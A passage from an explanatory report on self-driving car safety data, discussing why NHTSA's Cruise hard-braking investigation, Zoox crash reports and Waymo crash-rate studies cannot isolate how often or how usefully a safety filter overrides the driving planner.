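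None of the recall reports discussed here gives control bounds for other drivers, although the IEEE standard described earlier lists the limits that a developer needs. The reports also contain no override rates. The nearest figure to an override rate is in NHTSA's *Investigation* (2024), which analysed 7,632 occasions when Cruise's cars braked hard. The regulator selected these occasions by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate, and concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes.

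This count cannot be used to estimate how often a safety filter overrides the planner, because an ordinary planner also brakes hard when it detects a danger, and a filter can override the planner by steering or braking gently. NHTSA does not give the cars' mileage either, and no national rule requires companies to publish it.

The count also doesn't show whether the braking did more good than harm. Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 763. If the braking prevented a crash in 1% of the events, it prevented about 76 crashes and contributed to ten. If it did so in only 0.1%, it prevented about eight. To estimate the actual percentage, Cruise would have had to reconstruct each event and simulate it without the braking, and the result would depend on its model of the other driver.

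Even a detailed crash report may not settle whether an override was justified. Zoox reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that one of its cars "appropriately braked hard" when a cyclist on an electric bike veered into its path in San Francisco, but could not avoid contact. "Appropriately" is the company's own judgement. Crash reports also leave out overrides that prevent a collision. Recalls tend to miss successful overrides too, because they usually start with a crash or a complaint.

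Overall crash rates reflect the crashes that overrides prevented, but don't isolate the overrides' effect. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The institute also called for better federal monitoring of automated vehicles. In *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

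These are good results for the cars as a whole, and they make it unlikely that Waymo's software often misjudges other drivers with serious consequences. But they do not show how much of the safety comes from the planner and how much from any independent check. A cautious planner that a filter rarely overrides could have the same crash rate as an aggressive planner that a filter overrides every few minutes.
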